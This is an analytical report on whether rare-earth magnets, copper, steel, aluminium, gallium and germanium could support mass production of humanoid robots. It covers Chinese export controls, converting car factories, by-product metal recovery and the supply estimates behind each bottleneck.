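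Japan offers the best evidence of how much buyers can cut demand under pressure. China restricted exports in 2010, and some prices rose as much as tenfold. The Japanese government then funded programmes to redesign the motors in vehicles, industrial equipment and hard disk drives. According to the IEA, Japan's demand for rare earths is still nearly 30% below its 2010 level. Some of that decline probably reflects magnet factories moving to China, since Japan's share of the world's production of sintered magnets (the strongest kind, pressed from powder and baked) fell from nearly half in 2005 to about 5% in 2024. As with copper, a maximum share of 15% may be safer, which would limit production to 14 million robots a year.

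The price of NdPr oxide doubled from about $60,000 a tonne in July 2025 to more than $120,000 in February 2026. Chris Berry of the advisory firm House Mountain Partners told S&P Global that the rise was a sign of users "aggressively looking for this feedstock". 2025's humanoid robots contained only about 15 tonnes of NdPr, under 0.02% of supply, so any effect robots had on the price would have come from buyers expecting many more of them.

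### What electric cars could release

Electric cars are the obvious source of magnets. Alden estimates that 21 million were sold in 2025, including plug-in hybrids, with about 30,100 tonnes of NdFeB in their motors. That is 1.4 kg per car, less than half the amount in a humanoid. But car magnets run hotter than a humanoid's and contain 2.8 times as much heavy rare earth per kilogram.

Redirecting the magnet material from a year's electric cars would supply only 9.3 million humanoids. The heavy rare earths in those cars would be enough for about 26 million, but a robot needs the whole magnet, so total magnet mass sets the limit. Nearly two-thirds of the dysprosium would be left over. Robot makers would have to divert the metal before it was pressed into magnets, because car magnets are the wrong shape for robot joints.

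The IEA's totals for 2024 suggest that each electric car uses about 1.6 kg of magnet, close to Alden's figure. The IEA puts demand for magnet rare earths at about 90,000 tonnes that year and attributes 9% of it to electric car motors. Drivers bought 17 million electric cars, and the calculation assumes that rare earths make up 30% of the magnet. The IEA's direct estimate of 2 to 4 kg per motor is higher, and would make cars a bigger source than Alden thinks.

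The magnets used in electric cars therefore can't make up a 30% share on their own. Robot makers would have to take the other two-thirds of that share from wind turbines, factory motors, household appliances, electronics and the many small motors and sensors in ordinary cars. Some of these buyers use only a few grams at a time, so they would hardly notice a higher price. Carmakers have an alternative, since about a third of battery-electric cars already run on motors without NdFeB magnets.

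### The balance problem

No mine produces dysprosium alone. Rare earths are so chemically similar that they occur in the same minerals, and each deposit holds them in its own fixed proportions. A company that wants more of one element has to mine and process the others too. This is the balance problem, which the IEA calls the "basket problem".

For each tonne of dysprosium produced in 2024, the world also produced about 32 tonnes of NdPr and 35 tonnes of cerium and lanthanum. Industry uses cerium and lanthanum to polish glass and make catalysts, and has little need for more. In 2025 cerium oxide sold for $1.71 per kilogram and lanthanum oxide for $1.00, according to Johnston. The four magnet metals make up about half of rare-earth output by weight and 96% by value, so their sales have to cover nearly all of a mine's costs, including disposing of the radioactive thorium that many of these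 ores contain.

Humanoid robots would use the magnet metals in nearly the proportions in which mines already produce them. A robot magnet contains about 16 parts of NdPr to one of dysprosium, and the ratio in world supply is about 18 to one, counting terbium as dysprosium equivalent. Ten million robots would therefore take similar shares of the light and heavy supply. Electric car magnets need proportionally more dysprosium, with a ratio of about five to one. If carmakers ran short of dysprosium, producing more of it from average ore would create a large surplus of NdPr.

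Mining NdPr for robots would still leave cerium and lanthanum over, about a kilogram of the two for each machine. At ten million robots a year, this would add some 10,000 tonnes to a market of nearly 100,000. At a billion a year, the leftover metal would be about ten times the present market, and mining companies would have to store or dump most of it. That would make NdPr more expensive but not unobtainable.

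Mining companies can change the mix of rare earths they produce by choosing different deposits. The hard-rock mines at Mountain Pass in California and Mount Weld in Australia produce mostly light rare earths. Clays in southern China, Myanmar and Brazil hold a higher proportion of heavy ones. Miners can wash the metals out of the clay with a salt solution instead of crushing rock, but the solution can contaminate groundwater. Myanmar mined more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, largely in informal operations, but fighting over local control closed the border with China late that year. Brazil's Serra Verde mine, which has worked a clay deposit since 2024, is the only significant source of heavy rare earths outside Asia, according to Alden. It aims to produce 6,400 tonnes of mixed rare-earth oxides a year by the end of 2027, compared with about 2,000 tonnes for all of Brazil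 in 2025.

### Where supply outside China runs short

China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% and made 94% of the sintered magnets, according to the IEA. For robot makers elsewhere, the share of supply that comes from outside China therefore shrinks at each step after mining.

Alden estimates that mines outside China and Myanmar produce about 16,000 tonnes of NdPr a year, enough for 17 million robots if no one else used any. Refineries outside China produce only 7,800 tonnes, enough for 8.5 million. The IEA estimates that magnet factories outside China meet 14% of demand there, which totals about 40,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year. Their output would be enough for fewer than 6 million robots. Tesla's eventual target of a million humanoids a year would take more than a sixth of that output.

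Most of the extra ore mined outside China can currently be refined only in China. The IEA calculates that meeting 2035 demand outside China without Chinese supply would require doubling mining capacity, quadrupling refining capacity and increasing magnet capacity sixfold, all on top of the expansions that existing producers plan. According to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*, the German company Schaeffler is building robot joints in volume, but the magnets inside them still depend on Chinese refining. The EU wants no single outside country to supply more than 65% of its consumption of these metals by 2030.

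Equipment and skill are harder to get than money. The IEA puts the investment needed over the next decade at $60 billion, less than the leading technology companies invested in two average months of 2025. Separating heavy rare earths can take up to 40 times as many processing stages as separating light ones. Few companies outside China make the furnaces, presses and alloy casters that magnet factories need, and delivery often takes several years. China has also restricted exports of the relevant technology since December 2023. Plants that turn oxide into metal, the step between refinery and magnet factory, are also in short supply.

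Factories are nonetheless opening sooner than most mines could. In 2025, the American company MP Materials started a magnet plant in the United States, and the Canadian company Neo Performance Materials started one in Estonia. MP plans a much larger plant for 2028. SMM's *US MP to Launch Dysprosium & Terbium Output by Mid-2026* (2025) reported that MP also planned to separate more than 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year, enough for at least 3.5 million robots. According to Johnston, no American company had produced heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities as of 2025.

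If every announced project succeeds, factories outside China will make about 57,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets in 2035. China exported the same amount of rare-earth magnets in 2025. The new factories' output could therefore replace today's Chinese exports but would leave very little for a robot industry.

### Export controls at the end of 2026

China has two sets of export restrictions, and only one is in force. Under that set, exporters have needed a licence since April 2025 to sell dysprosium, terbium, five other elements and magnets containing them abroad. China has never suspended this requirement, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes, but it has begun giving selected exporters general licences that cover many shipments. Refined NdPr is exempt, so foreign magnet makers can still buy it freely.

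In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which added five more elements and processing equipment. They would also have required a Chinese licence for goods made abroad if more than 0.1% of their content was Chinese rare earths. A 60 kg humanoid with a kilogram of rare earths in its magnets would be far above that limit. China suspended these rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by just two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

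Japan's experience shows how tight a licensing system can become. In January 2026 China tightened controls on goods with possible military uses bound for Japan. Japan's dysprosium imports then fell 82% to 13 tonnes in the first half of the year, and in four of the six months none came from China. *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (Global Times, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, took these figures from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and Japanese government statistics. Thirteen tonnes would supply about 230,000 humanoids. China has treated Europe more leniently. In October 2026 its commerce ministry offered to keep facilitating licences for European buyers but asked for concessions in return, according to *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (Global Times, 2026).

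A complete cut-off would reduce the number of robots built outside China far more than the world total. If foreign robot makers had to rely on magnets made outside China and could take 30% of them, they could build about 1.7 million robots a year, about a sixteenth of the 28 million possible with access to the whole world's supply. Chinese robot makers, who already ship most of the world's humanoids, would have more magnets available.

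### Motors that need less rare earth

A robot maker can use less dysprosium and terbium without giving up NdFeB magnets, through grain-boundary diffusion or better cooling. Some magnet makers responded to the April 2025 controls by replacing the two elements with holmium or gadolinium. Gadolinium was already controlled, and China put holmium on its October list, so the supply of these replacements depends on the suspension lasting and on China granting licences. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate more heat than NdFeB, but samarium has also needed a licence since April 2025.

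Replacing the magnet altogether is harder. The table gives the IEA's figures for the main candidates.

| Magnet | Energy product (MGOe) | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| NdFeB with little or no heavy rare earth | 30–45 | Still needs NdPr |
| Iron nitride | 35–40 in theory | Loses nitrogen and stability when hot, unproven at scale |
| Aluminium-nickel-cobalt | 5–9 | Bulky, easier to demagnetise, needs cobalt |
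| Iron-cobalt and improved ferrite composites | 5–8 | Hard to manufacture, long-term reliability unknown |
| Ferrite | 3–5 | Heavy and brittle, poor when hot |

Ferrite is the only one of these that robot makers could buy cheaply in very large amounts today. Although a ferrite magnet is about a tenth as strong as a rare-earth magnet, Alden estimates that a ferrite motor needs to be only about 30% heavier to give the same torque, because the designer can use more magnet and a larger rotor. If motors made up a quarter of a 60 kg robot, the change would add 4.5 kg, and moving that extra weight would use more battery power. Alden thinks ferrite would probably work for most joints but not for the hands, where there is no room for bigger motors. The IEA is more doubtful and calls ferrite inefficient for compact motors.

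Iron nitride would be a much better replacement if it reached its theoretical strength, since it contains no rare earths and little that is scarce. The American company Niron Magnetics has begun building a factory in Minnesota to make it for cars and electronics. Heat is the difficulty for robots, because the joint motors in which designers use dysprosium would also put iron nitride under the most strain. In Japan, Proterial and Aichi Steel are also developing magnets without rare earths, according to S&P Global.

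Motors can also work without permanent magnets, by using electric current to create both magnetic fields. This works well in a moving car, but a robot spends much of its time holding still, with an arm raised or its knees slightly bent. A magnet-free motor then has to keep drawing current to maintain a field that a permanent magnet would supply without power, which drains the battery and heats the joint. Such motors could help robot makers more if carmakers adopted them, because a complete switch by electric cars would free the magnets needed for those 9.3 million robots. Adamas points out that magnet-free motors would also need more copper.

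Higher gear ratios reduce the amount of magnet material a robot needs, and the parts already exist. Switching from quasi-direct drive, at the top of Alden's range, to high gearing, at the bottom, cuts magnet use by more than half. But the robot loses some energy to friction, its joints yield less easily when they hit something, and its maker has to buy precision gearboxes, which Denain and Rivière found to be the scarcest component. Alden disagrees and thinks gearboxes do not hold back Western manufacturers.

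The two most practical changes could be combined. If every humanoid used high gearing, and ferrite replaced three-quarters of the remaining NdFeB, each robot would need 0.5 kg of NdFeB instead of 3.25 kg. The same 30% of NdPr supply would then be enough for about 185 million robots a year instead of 28 million. That allows 2.7 more doublings of output, which would take less than a year and a half if output doubles every six months and nearly three years if it doubles annually. A billion such robots a year would still need 1.6 times the NdPr that the world refined in 2024.

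## Steel and aluminium from the car industry turned to robots

Magnets and copper make up only a few kilograms of a humanoid robot. Much of the rest is steel and aluminium, which car factories already turn into machines in huge quantities.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that car factories could switch to making robots. Industrial robot makers build hundreds of thousands of machines a year, while carmakers build over 60 million cars and take in more than $2 trillion. Shulman estimated that if the car industry made robots instead of cars, with the same total mass, it could produce a billion human-sized robots a year. American factories switched to military production within a few years in the Second World War, and Shulman expected a conversion managed by AI to go better. AI systems could guide untrained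 workers through each movement by smartphone and headset, so factories would need fewer skilled workers.

Todd estimated how many robots carmakers could build if they converted their factories. Ninety million vehicles a year at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 million tonnes. If the converted factories produced half as much mass as before, and each robot weighed 80 kg, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounded to a billion. If carmakers did not convert their factories, robot makers starting from 10,000 a year would have to double their output nearly 17 times to reach a billion.

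### The metal in a year's vehicles

More recent figures give a slightly larger mass. The world built 96.4 million vehicles in 2025, according to *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, a release from OICA, the carmakers' international association. The average new car or van weighs just over 1.5 tonnes, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Trends in the global vehicle fleet 2023* (2023). Multiplying the two gives about 145 million tonnes, the mass of 2.4 billion 60 kg robots. The true mass is somewhat higher because the vehicle count includes trucks and buses.

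Steel and iron make up about 64% of the weight of a combustion-engine car and 53% of a battery-electric one, according to CRU's *Will carmakers switch back from aluminium to steel*. Aluminium makes up 11% and 15%, respectively. Opportimes (2026) reported that battery-electric cars were 16% of the light vehicles built in 2025, so the average vehicle is about 62% steel and iron and 12% aluminium by weight. For copper, we use S&P's estimate of 4.0 million tonnes a year for vehicles.

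The table compares these amounts with world totals, assuming each humanoid contains 20 kg of steel, 20 kg of aluminium and 6 kg of copper. The copper figure is the middle of S&P's range, and the other two are round guesses.

| Metal | In vehicles built in 2025 | World total in 2025 | Vehicles' share | Robots the vehicle metal could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel and iron | 90 million tonnes | 1,718 million (finished steel used) | 5% | 4.5 billion |
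| Aluminium | 17 million tonnes | 74 million (primary metal only) | 23% | 840 million |
| Copper | 4.0 million tonnes | 28 million (including old scrap) | 14% | 670 million |

The steel total comes from *World Steel in Figures 2026*, published by worldsteel, the steelmakers' association. The aluminium total is calculated from Mysteel's figures for China, which produced 44.2 million tonnes, or 60% of the world's output. Both shares are rough. Carmakers buy more steel than ends up in the car, because stamping body panels leaves offcuts. The aluminium share is too high, because the world total excludes recycled metal and carmakers use a lot of it.

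Making a billion robots a year would take about 1% of the world's annual steel output, or less than 4% even if each robot's full 60 kg were steel. It would also take 27% of primary aluminium output and 21% of copper output, so an industry of that size would strain the supply of both. Shulman also considered a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry, making ten billion humanoids a year. Those would need 2.7 times the world's present primary aluminium output and 12% of its steel output.

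### What equal mass leaves out

Prices suggest that a kilogram of robot is harder to make than a kilogram of car, a difference that matching robots to cars by weight ignores. The IEA puts the world car market at about $2.9 trillion a year, or roughly $20 per kilogram. A 60 kg humanoid at Binder's price of $30,000 costs $500 per kilogram. Some of that gap will close as production grows, but even at the $10,000 Todd expects after a thousandfold increase, an 80 kg robot would cost about six times as much per kilogram as a car.

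Most of the difference is in small, precise parts. A billion humanoids with 36 motors each would need 36 billion motors, plus gearboxes, sensors and electronics. One reader told Todd that a modern electric car is little more than a skateboard with a box around it, whereas a robot has many joints that need fine machining and individual calibration. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. In the LessWrong discussion of Todd's post, another commenter thought the gap was much smaller, since cars and humanoids, both of which Tesla makes, share batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and neither needs a clean room.

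A car body is mostly thin sheet steel that presses can stretch into shape, while a robot's gears need hard alloy steels and its motor cores need steel with added silicon. Robot makers would therefore have to order different alloys from the mills instead of taking over the carmakers' deliveries.

In a study published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots could be made at RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility. Their figure was about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot that car factories make. If converted car plants did no better than RoboFab, the whole industry could make about 87 million humanoids a year, far fewer than the 2.4 billion estimated by weight.

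The floor-space estimate is probably too low. RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, and the estimate assumes it will reach 60% of its target of 10,000. A humanoid also takes up less room than a car, so a mature factory should fit more assembly lines. But if the estimate is roughly right, carmakers who converted their plants would free far more metal than the robots would need. Eighty-seven million humanoids weigh about 5 million tonnes, less than 4% of the mass of the cars they would replace. In either case, magnet supply would limit production first, because 30% of the world's NdPr is enough for only 28 million robots a year.

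### How fast factories could switch

Denain and Rivière estimated in two ways how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They did not try to model the conversion of the car industry.

Weapons production grew faster after demand shocks in two major wars. American fighter-plane output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War demand shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. The rate rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold for American tanks and from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold for Soviet tanks. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American and European shell production went from almost no growth to growing 1.7-fold a year. In these cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2.

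Two other examples fall outside that range. The factor for American synthetic rubber rose from about 1 to 4.65, but the industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. The factor for small piloted drones of the kind used in Ukraine rose only from 1.11 to 1.32.

They multiplied each robot type's current annual growth by this range of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots now grows 2.3-fold a year, doubling every 10 months. The multiplication raises that to roughly 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to seven months.

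Growth at these wartime rates would not deliver a billion humanoids in five years. Starting from 16,000 a year, it would take more than seven years to reach a billion at the growth rate of American tank production, and nearly eleven at that of fighter planes. The LessWrong commenter who thought five years was possible without superhuman AI assumed tenfold growth every year. Todd conceded in reply that wartime industry had not quite managed that.

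Denain and Rivière's second method was to look at what a robot maker would have to build and buy. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Elsewhere a new plant usually takes two years or more, so converting an old one saves more time there than in China. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville factory from combustion to electric cars, which is an easier change than from cars to robots.

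Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

Parts would limit robot production more than buildings would. The next table compares the gearbox limit of 500,000 humanoids a year with the limits for other parts, again assuming that robot makers buy all current output.

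| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes (hips and thighs) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes (elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears (wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Each humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes and four cycloidal ones. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, enough for about half a million humanoids. That many humanoids would weigh 30,000 tonnes, the same as 20,000 cars. Production would have to double more than ten times from that level before it used as much aluminium as vehicles do now.

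Gearbox makers can expand production because the parts need tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would reduce the number of humanoids that output could supply. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of gearboxes per robot could triple or more.

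The estimates below combine both methods. They are yearly rates at the end of 2030, assuming the surge in demand begins at the end of 2027.

| Robot type | Built in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Readily achievable by 2030 | Plausible with fast expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
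| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The world also built about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, a number that takes eight years to double, and 33 million wheeled robots.

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Shulman assumes the opposite on both points and expects the number of robots eventually to double within months. Because the assumptions differ, the results don't contradict each other. The disagreement is about how much AI could speed up the construction of gearbox plants and assembly lines. Todd guesses that AI could make it 2 to 10 times faster. The sceptical view in Cotra and Lee's conversation is that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years.

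The difference matters for metal supply only at very high levels of robot production. Ten million humanoids a year would barely affect demand for metal, since together they would weigh as much as 400,000 cars, or 0.4% of the vehicles built in 2025.

### Who would give up the metal

China's use of finished steel fell from 954 million tonnes in 2021 to 796 million in 2025, according to worldsteel. That drop of 158 million tonnes is nearly eight times what a billion robots a year would need. OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* attributes the decline in 2025 to the slump in Chinese property. Analysts and steel mills quoted in S&P Global's *China's property slowdown continues to drag down rebar market* (2026) thought demand for construction steel could keep falling through 2027.

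Higher steel use in other countries has partly offset China's decline. World use fell by 123 million tonnes over the same four years, less than the drop in China alone. Demand is growing fastest in India, where worldsteel expects use to be 26 million tonnes higher in 2027 than in 2025. Even so, worldsteel forecasts world demand of 1,752 million tonnes in 2027, according to EUROMETAL's *Worldsteel cuts global steel demand forecast on China slowdown* (2026). That is 89 million tonnes less than the world used in 2021, so much of the necessary mining and steelmaking capacity must already exist.

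Steel mills have also shown they can change products. In the first nine months of 2026, Chinese mills made 17.2 million tonnes less rebar (the ribbed bar that reinforces concrete) and 4.9 million tonnes more medium plate than a year earlier. China Daily's *Steel sector shifts to high-quality development amid market headwinds* (2026) reports these figures from the Chinese steelmakers' association. Manufacturers now use 52% of China's steel.

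The spare capacity may not last, because the Chinese government wants tighter limits on steel capacity and output. It could use the same powers to direct steel to robot makers, as the American government directed metal to arms makers in the Second World War. Neither bidding for steel nor state orders would cause much hardship while mills have idle capacity. Property developers, builders and home buyers lost from the fall in steel use, for reasons unrelated to robots.

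Taking metal from cars would be far more visible. If carmakers converted half their capacity, as in one variant of Todd's calculation, buyers would get about 48 million fewer vehicles a year. Used-car prices would rise, and the drop would show up in monthly sales figures. Carmakers might profit from the conversion, but makers of seats, windscreens and tyres would lose most of their orders from the converted plants. About 80% of the value added in car manufacturing comes from the EU, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States, according to the IEA, so the damage would fall mainly on places whose governments have the means to intervene.

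If people who replace their car every ten years kept it for eleven, they would buy about 9% fewer cars in the long run. That would free 1.5 million tonnes of aluminium a year, enough for about 76 million robots. Robot makers could easily pay enough for aluminium to make this happen, since the 20 kg in each robot would cost only $200 even at $10 a kilogram.

Carmakers could also free up aluminium without building fewer cars. They had been using more of it to save weight, partly to meet emissions rules and partly to make up for heavy batteries. CRU notes that policy changes have reduced the pressure to save weight. Replacing a third of carmakers' aluminium with steel would free up 5.6 million tonnes a year but make cars heavier. Some of that aluminium, however, would go to manufacturers that are using it to replace copper.

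### Smelters and data centres

Aluminium ore is plentiful. The expensive step is smelting, in which an electric current separates the metal from its oxide. Making a tonne of primary aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, and the world's smelters use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

Data centres can pay far more for power than aluminium smelters can. A rise of $10 per megawatt-hour adds $140 to the cost of a tonne of aluminium. The same rise costs a one-gigawatt data centre running at full load $88 million a year, less than 2% of the roughly $5 billion that S&P estimates such a site costs to build.

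American aluminium smelters are already in a weak position. Only two ran at full capacity throughout 2025, according to *Aluminum*, a US Geological Survey summary (Merrill, 2026). A smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, has been shut since 2022 and one in New Madrid, Missouri, since 2024. Data centres could make it harder for either plant to find affordable power and reopen, though they did not cause the Hawesville closure, which came before the AI boom. American smelters, including the idle ones, have a combined capacity of 1.31 million tonnes a year. Running them all at full capacity would take about 2.1 gigawatts, barely more than S&P's figure for the average new data-centre site.

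The roughly 20 gigawatts of data centres added worldwide in 2025 could, at full load, use as much electricity in a year as smelters need to make 12.5 million tonnes of aluminium, enough for more than 600 million robots. Data centres could therefore compete for power with the smelters that supply the robot factories.

New smelters may prevent this for some years. Mysteel reported in October 2026 that Chinese companies' plans to add 15 million tonnes of aluminium capacity abroad could push the world market into surplus. Recyclers can also supply aluminium by melting scrap, which takes only about 5% as much electricity as making new metal.

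## Gallium and germanium, metals recovered only alongside others

Nearly all of the world's gallium comes from the refineries that turn bauxite, the ore of aluminium, into aluminium oxide. *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Schnebele, 2026), puts output at about 900 tonnes in 2025, roughly a hundredth of the supply of NdPr. Germanium comes mostly from zinc ore and some kinds of coal, and most of its producers do not publish their output.

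AI processors are silicon chips, and gallium goes mainly into the parts around them. Gallium nitride switches current faster than silicon and wastes less energy, so it is useful in the power supplies that convert electricity from one voltage to another. A data centre does this several times between the grid and the chip. Gallium arsenide can turn current into light and light into current, so manufacturers use it in lasers and light detectors for optical links. The IEA found that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, which will require much more from the power electronics.

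Fibre optics is the largest American use of germanium, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), another USGS summary. Manufacturers add germanium dioxide to the fibre's glass core to keep the light inside it. The IEA lists high-performance fibre among the products for which germanium has few substitutes. Data-centre operators who replace copper links with fibre therefore use less copper, which is fairly plentiful, but need a little germanium, which is scarce.

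### Why nobody opens a gallium mine

A tonne of bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium on average. A refinery dissolves the ore in hot caustic soda to extract the aluminium oxide (alumina). Some of the gallium dissolves too, and it builds up because the refinery reuses the liquid. Collecting the gallium requires a recovery circuit, extra equipment that typically passes the liquid over a resin that gallium sticks to.

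A tonne of alumina takes about two tonnes of bauxite to make and cost American importers around $590 in 2025, according to *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026). Those two tonnes of bauxite contain 100 grams of gallium. A refinery that recovered a tenth of it would get 10 grams, worth $5.80 at the average American import price in 2025 of $580 per kilogram. That extra 1% of revenue may pay for a recovery circuit but cannot pay for a mine. At that recovery rate, gallium would have to cost about $59,000 per kilogram, a hundred times that price, to earn a refinery as much as the alumina does.

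Many other metals depend on a host in this way. *By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply* (Nassar, Graedel and Harper, 2015) gives the by-product share of world production for each of 62 metals and similar elements, mostly using data for 2008. The share was more than half for 38 of them. These figures are informed estimates, because buyers and sellers of minor metals usually trade under private contracts and few mines report what they recover.

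Nassar and colleagues then looked for metals with two further weaknesses, production concentrated in very few countries and less than 1% recycling at the end of a product's life. They found 18, including germanium, neodymium and dysprosium, but not gallium. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of each country's percentage share of production, and counted a score of 5,000 or more as extreme. China now produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which alone gives a score of about 9,800.

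They also proposed a stricter definition of dependence, based on whether a metal could pay for its own production. For one metal at one mine, it is

dependence = 100 × (1 − min(revenue from the metal / total cost of sales, 1)).

The total cost includes mining, processing and refining. The score runs from 0, for a metal whose revenue covers that whole cost, to 100, for a metal that brings in no revenue. If alumina's selling price approximates its cost, the gallium from the refinery above would score about 99.

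### Two limits on supply

A shortage of gallium could have two quite different causes. Refineries may not have enough recovery equipment, or they may already be getting all they can out of the ore they process. The most that they can supply in a year is the smaller of two quantities:

**maximum supply = min(C, H × g × r).**

The supply of gallium or germanium is limited by the smaller of C and H × g × r, where C is the installed recovery capacity, H is the amount of host ore processed, g is the ore's by-product content and r is the fraction that refineries can recover. If C is smaller, adding recovery circuits will increase supply; otherwise, more host ore has to be mined.

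The world produced about 150 million tonnes of alumina in 2025, which took roughly 300 million tonnes of bauxite. At 50 grams per tonne, that bauxite contained 15,000 tonnes of gallium. Estimating from mine output gives nearly 19,000 tonnes, since miners produced 440 million tonnes of bauxite and about 85% of bauxite goes to alumina refineries, according to USGS's *Bauxite and alumina statistics and information*. The table uses the lower estimate and treats all gallium as coming from bauxite, although a little comes from zinc.

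| Share of the gallium recovered | Tonnes per year | Compared with 2025 output |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (actual output) | 900 | 1 |
| 11% (all installed capacity in use) | 1,700 | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 3,750 | 4.2 times |
| 50% | 7,500 | 8.3 times |

If refineries can recover more than 11% of the gallium in their ore, equipment is the tighter of the two limits. Neither limit applied to the world as a whole in 2025, because the plants ran at a little over half their capacity.

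Nearly all of this equipment is in China, but much of the ore is elsewhere. Refineries outside China made about 57 million tonnes of alumina. At the average grade, the bauxite they used would have contained 5,700 tonnes of gallium. Japan and Russia, the only producers of primary gallium outside China, made about nine tonnes. If refineries outside China recovered 16% of the gallium in their bauxite, they would match China's entire output without any extra mining.

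These totals give only a rough idea of what refineries could profitably extract. In *An abundance of key elements*, an article for the compound-semiconductor industry, Frenzel warns against multiplying total ore by average content, because by-product concentrations differ greatly between mines and recovery is profitable only above a certain concentration. It is better to estimate each mine separately and add up the ones worth using. Mine operators seldom publish the composition of their ore, so Frenzel's team at the Helmholtz Institute Freiberg drew plausible concentrations at random for each geological type of mine. They repeated this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to get a range for the world total.

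Using this approach, Frenzel, Ketris and colleagues (2016), in *On the current and future availability of gallium*, found that bauxite and zinc ores could yield at least five times as much gallium as the world then produced, and coal at least another 1.3 times as much. World output has grown since then, but if it had doubled while the ore supply stayed the same, bauxite and zinc ores could still yield at least two and a half times that output. They expected the lower end of their estimate to be enough until at least 2050 if growth followed past trends, and concluded that the main limit was installed capacity.

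Nassar and colleagues stress that a higher price does little to increase the supply of a by-product. This is compatible with Frenzel's result, because ore can contain gallium that nobody has much reason to extract. A smelter or refinery makes its money from the host metal, so it tends to invest there first. Frenzel adds that by-product markets are so small that one large new plant could cause a glut and lose money on its own output. Indium, a zinc by-product used in screens and solar cells, had a similar problem when China's Fanya Metal Exchange collapsed in 2015. The market lost a large buyer, and the price fell for years.

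### Indium and the limit set by zinc

Indium is also the best example of a metal whose output is closer to the limit set by its host, zinc. Frenzel estimated that with 2014 prices and technology, producers could roughly double their indium output to at least 1,500 tonnes a year. Higher prices would add little beyond that, because most of the zinc ore containing enough indium would already be in use.

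Frenzel applied this to a solar technology that needs 2.5 grams of indium per square metre. Using it for all the solar power that the IEA then thought necessary by 2040 would have taken 2,200 tonnes of indium a year, about three times the world's output. Extra recovery circuits could supply 1,500 tonnes of that. Supplying the rest would require about 47% more of the same kinds of ore. Zinc miners would be unlikely to expand that much for indium, because the industry recovered only about 51 grams of it per tonne of zinc in 2016, according to *Materials, energy, water, and emissions nexus impacts on the future contribution*, a study of metals for solar power.

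Germanium falls between the two. Frenzel thought its output, like gallium's, could rise at least fivefold, but that higher prices would not increase the maximum much further. Refiners seem to have been producing well below that maximum. The solar study found that they recovered 7 grams of germanium per tonne of zinc in 2016, and that this ratio had fallen over time while indium's had risen.

### What American mines throw away

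Elizabeth Holley, a mining engineer at the Colorado School of Mines, led the most detailed study of by-products that mines already dig up and discard. *By-product recovery from US metal mines could reduce import reliance* (Holley, Hadden and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) covered 70 elements at 54 active mines. Holley's team combined each mine's yearly production with concentrations from more than 26,000 ore samples, collected by the geological surveys of the United States, Canada and Australia. They then used repeated random sampling to estimate how much of each element the mines dug up but did not sell.

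Recovering 90% of the material discarded at U.S. mines could meet nearly all of America's needs, with only platinum and palladium falling short, according to Kirshner's *U.S. already has the critical minerals it needs*, an article from Holley's university. Science News' *Useful metals get unearthed in U.S. mines, then they're tossed* reports that recovering less than 1% of the discarded germanium would replace all germanium imports, and that about 1% would be enough for gallium. The figure for lithium was 4%. The Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska appears to have the most germanium, according to Grist.

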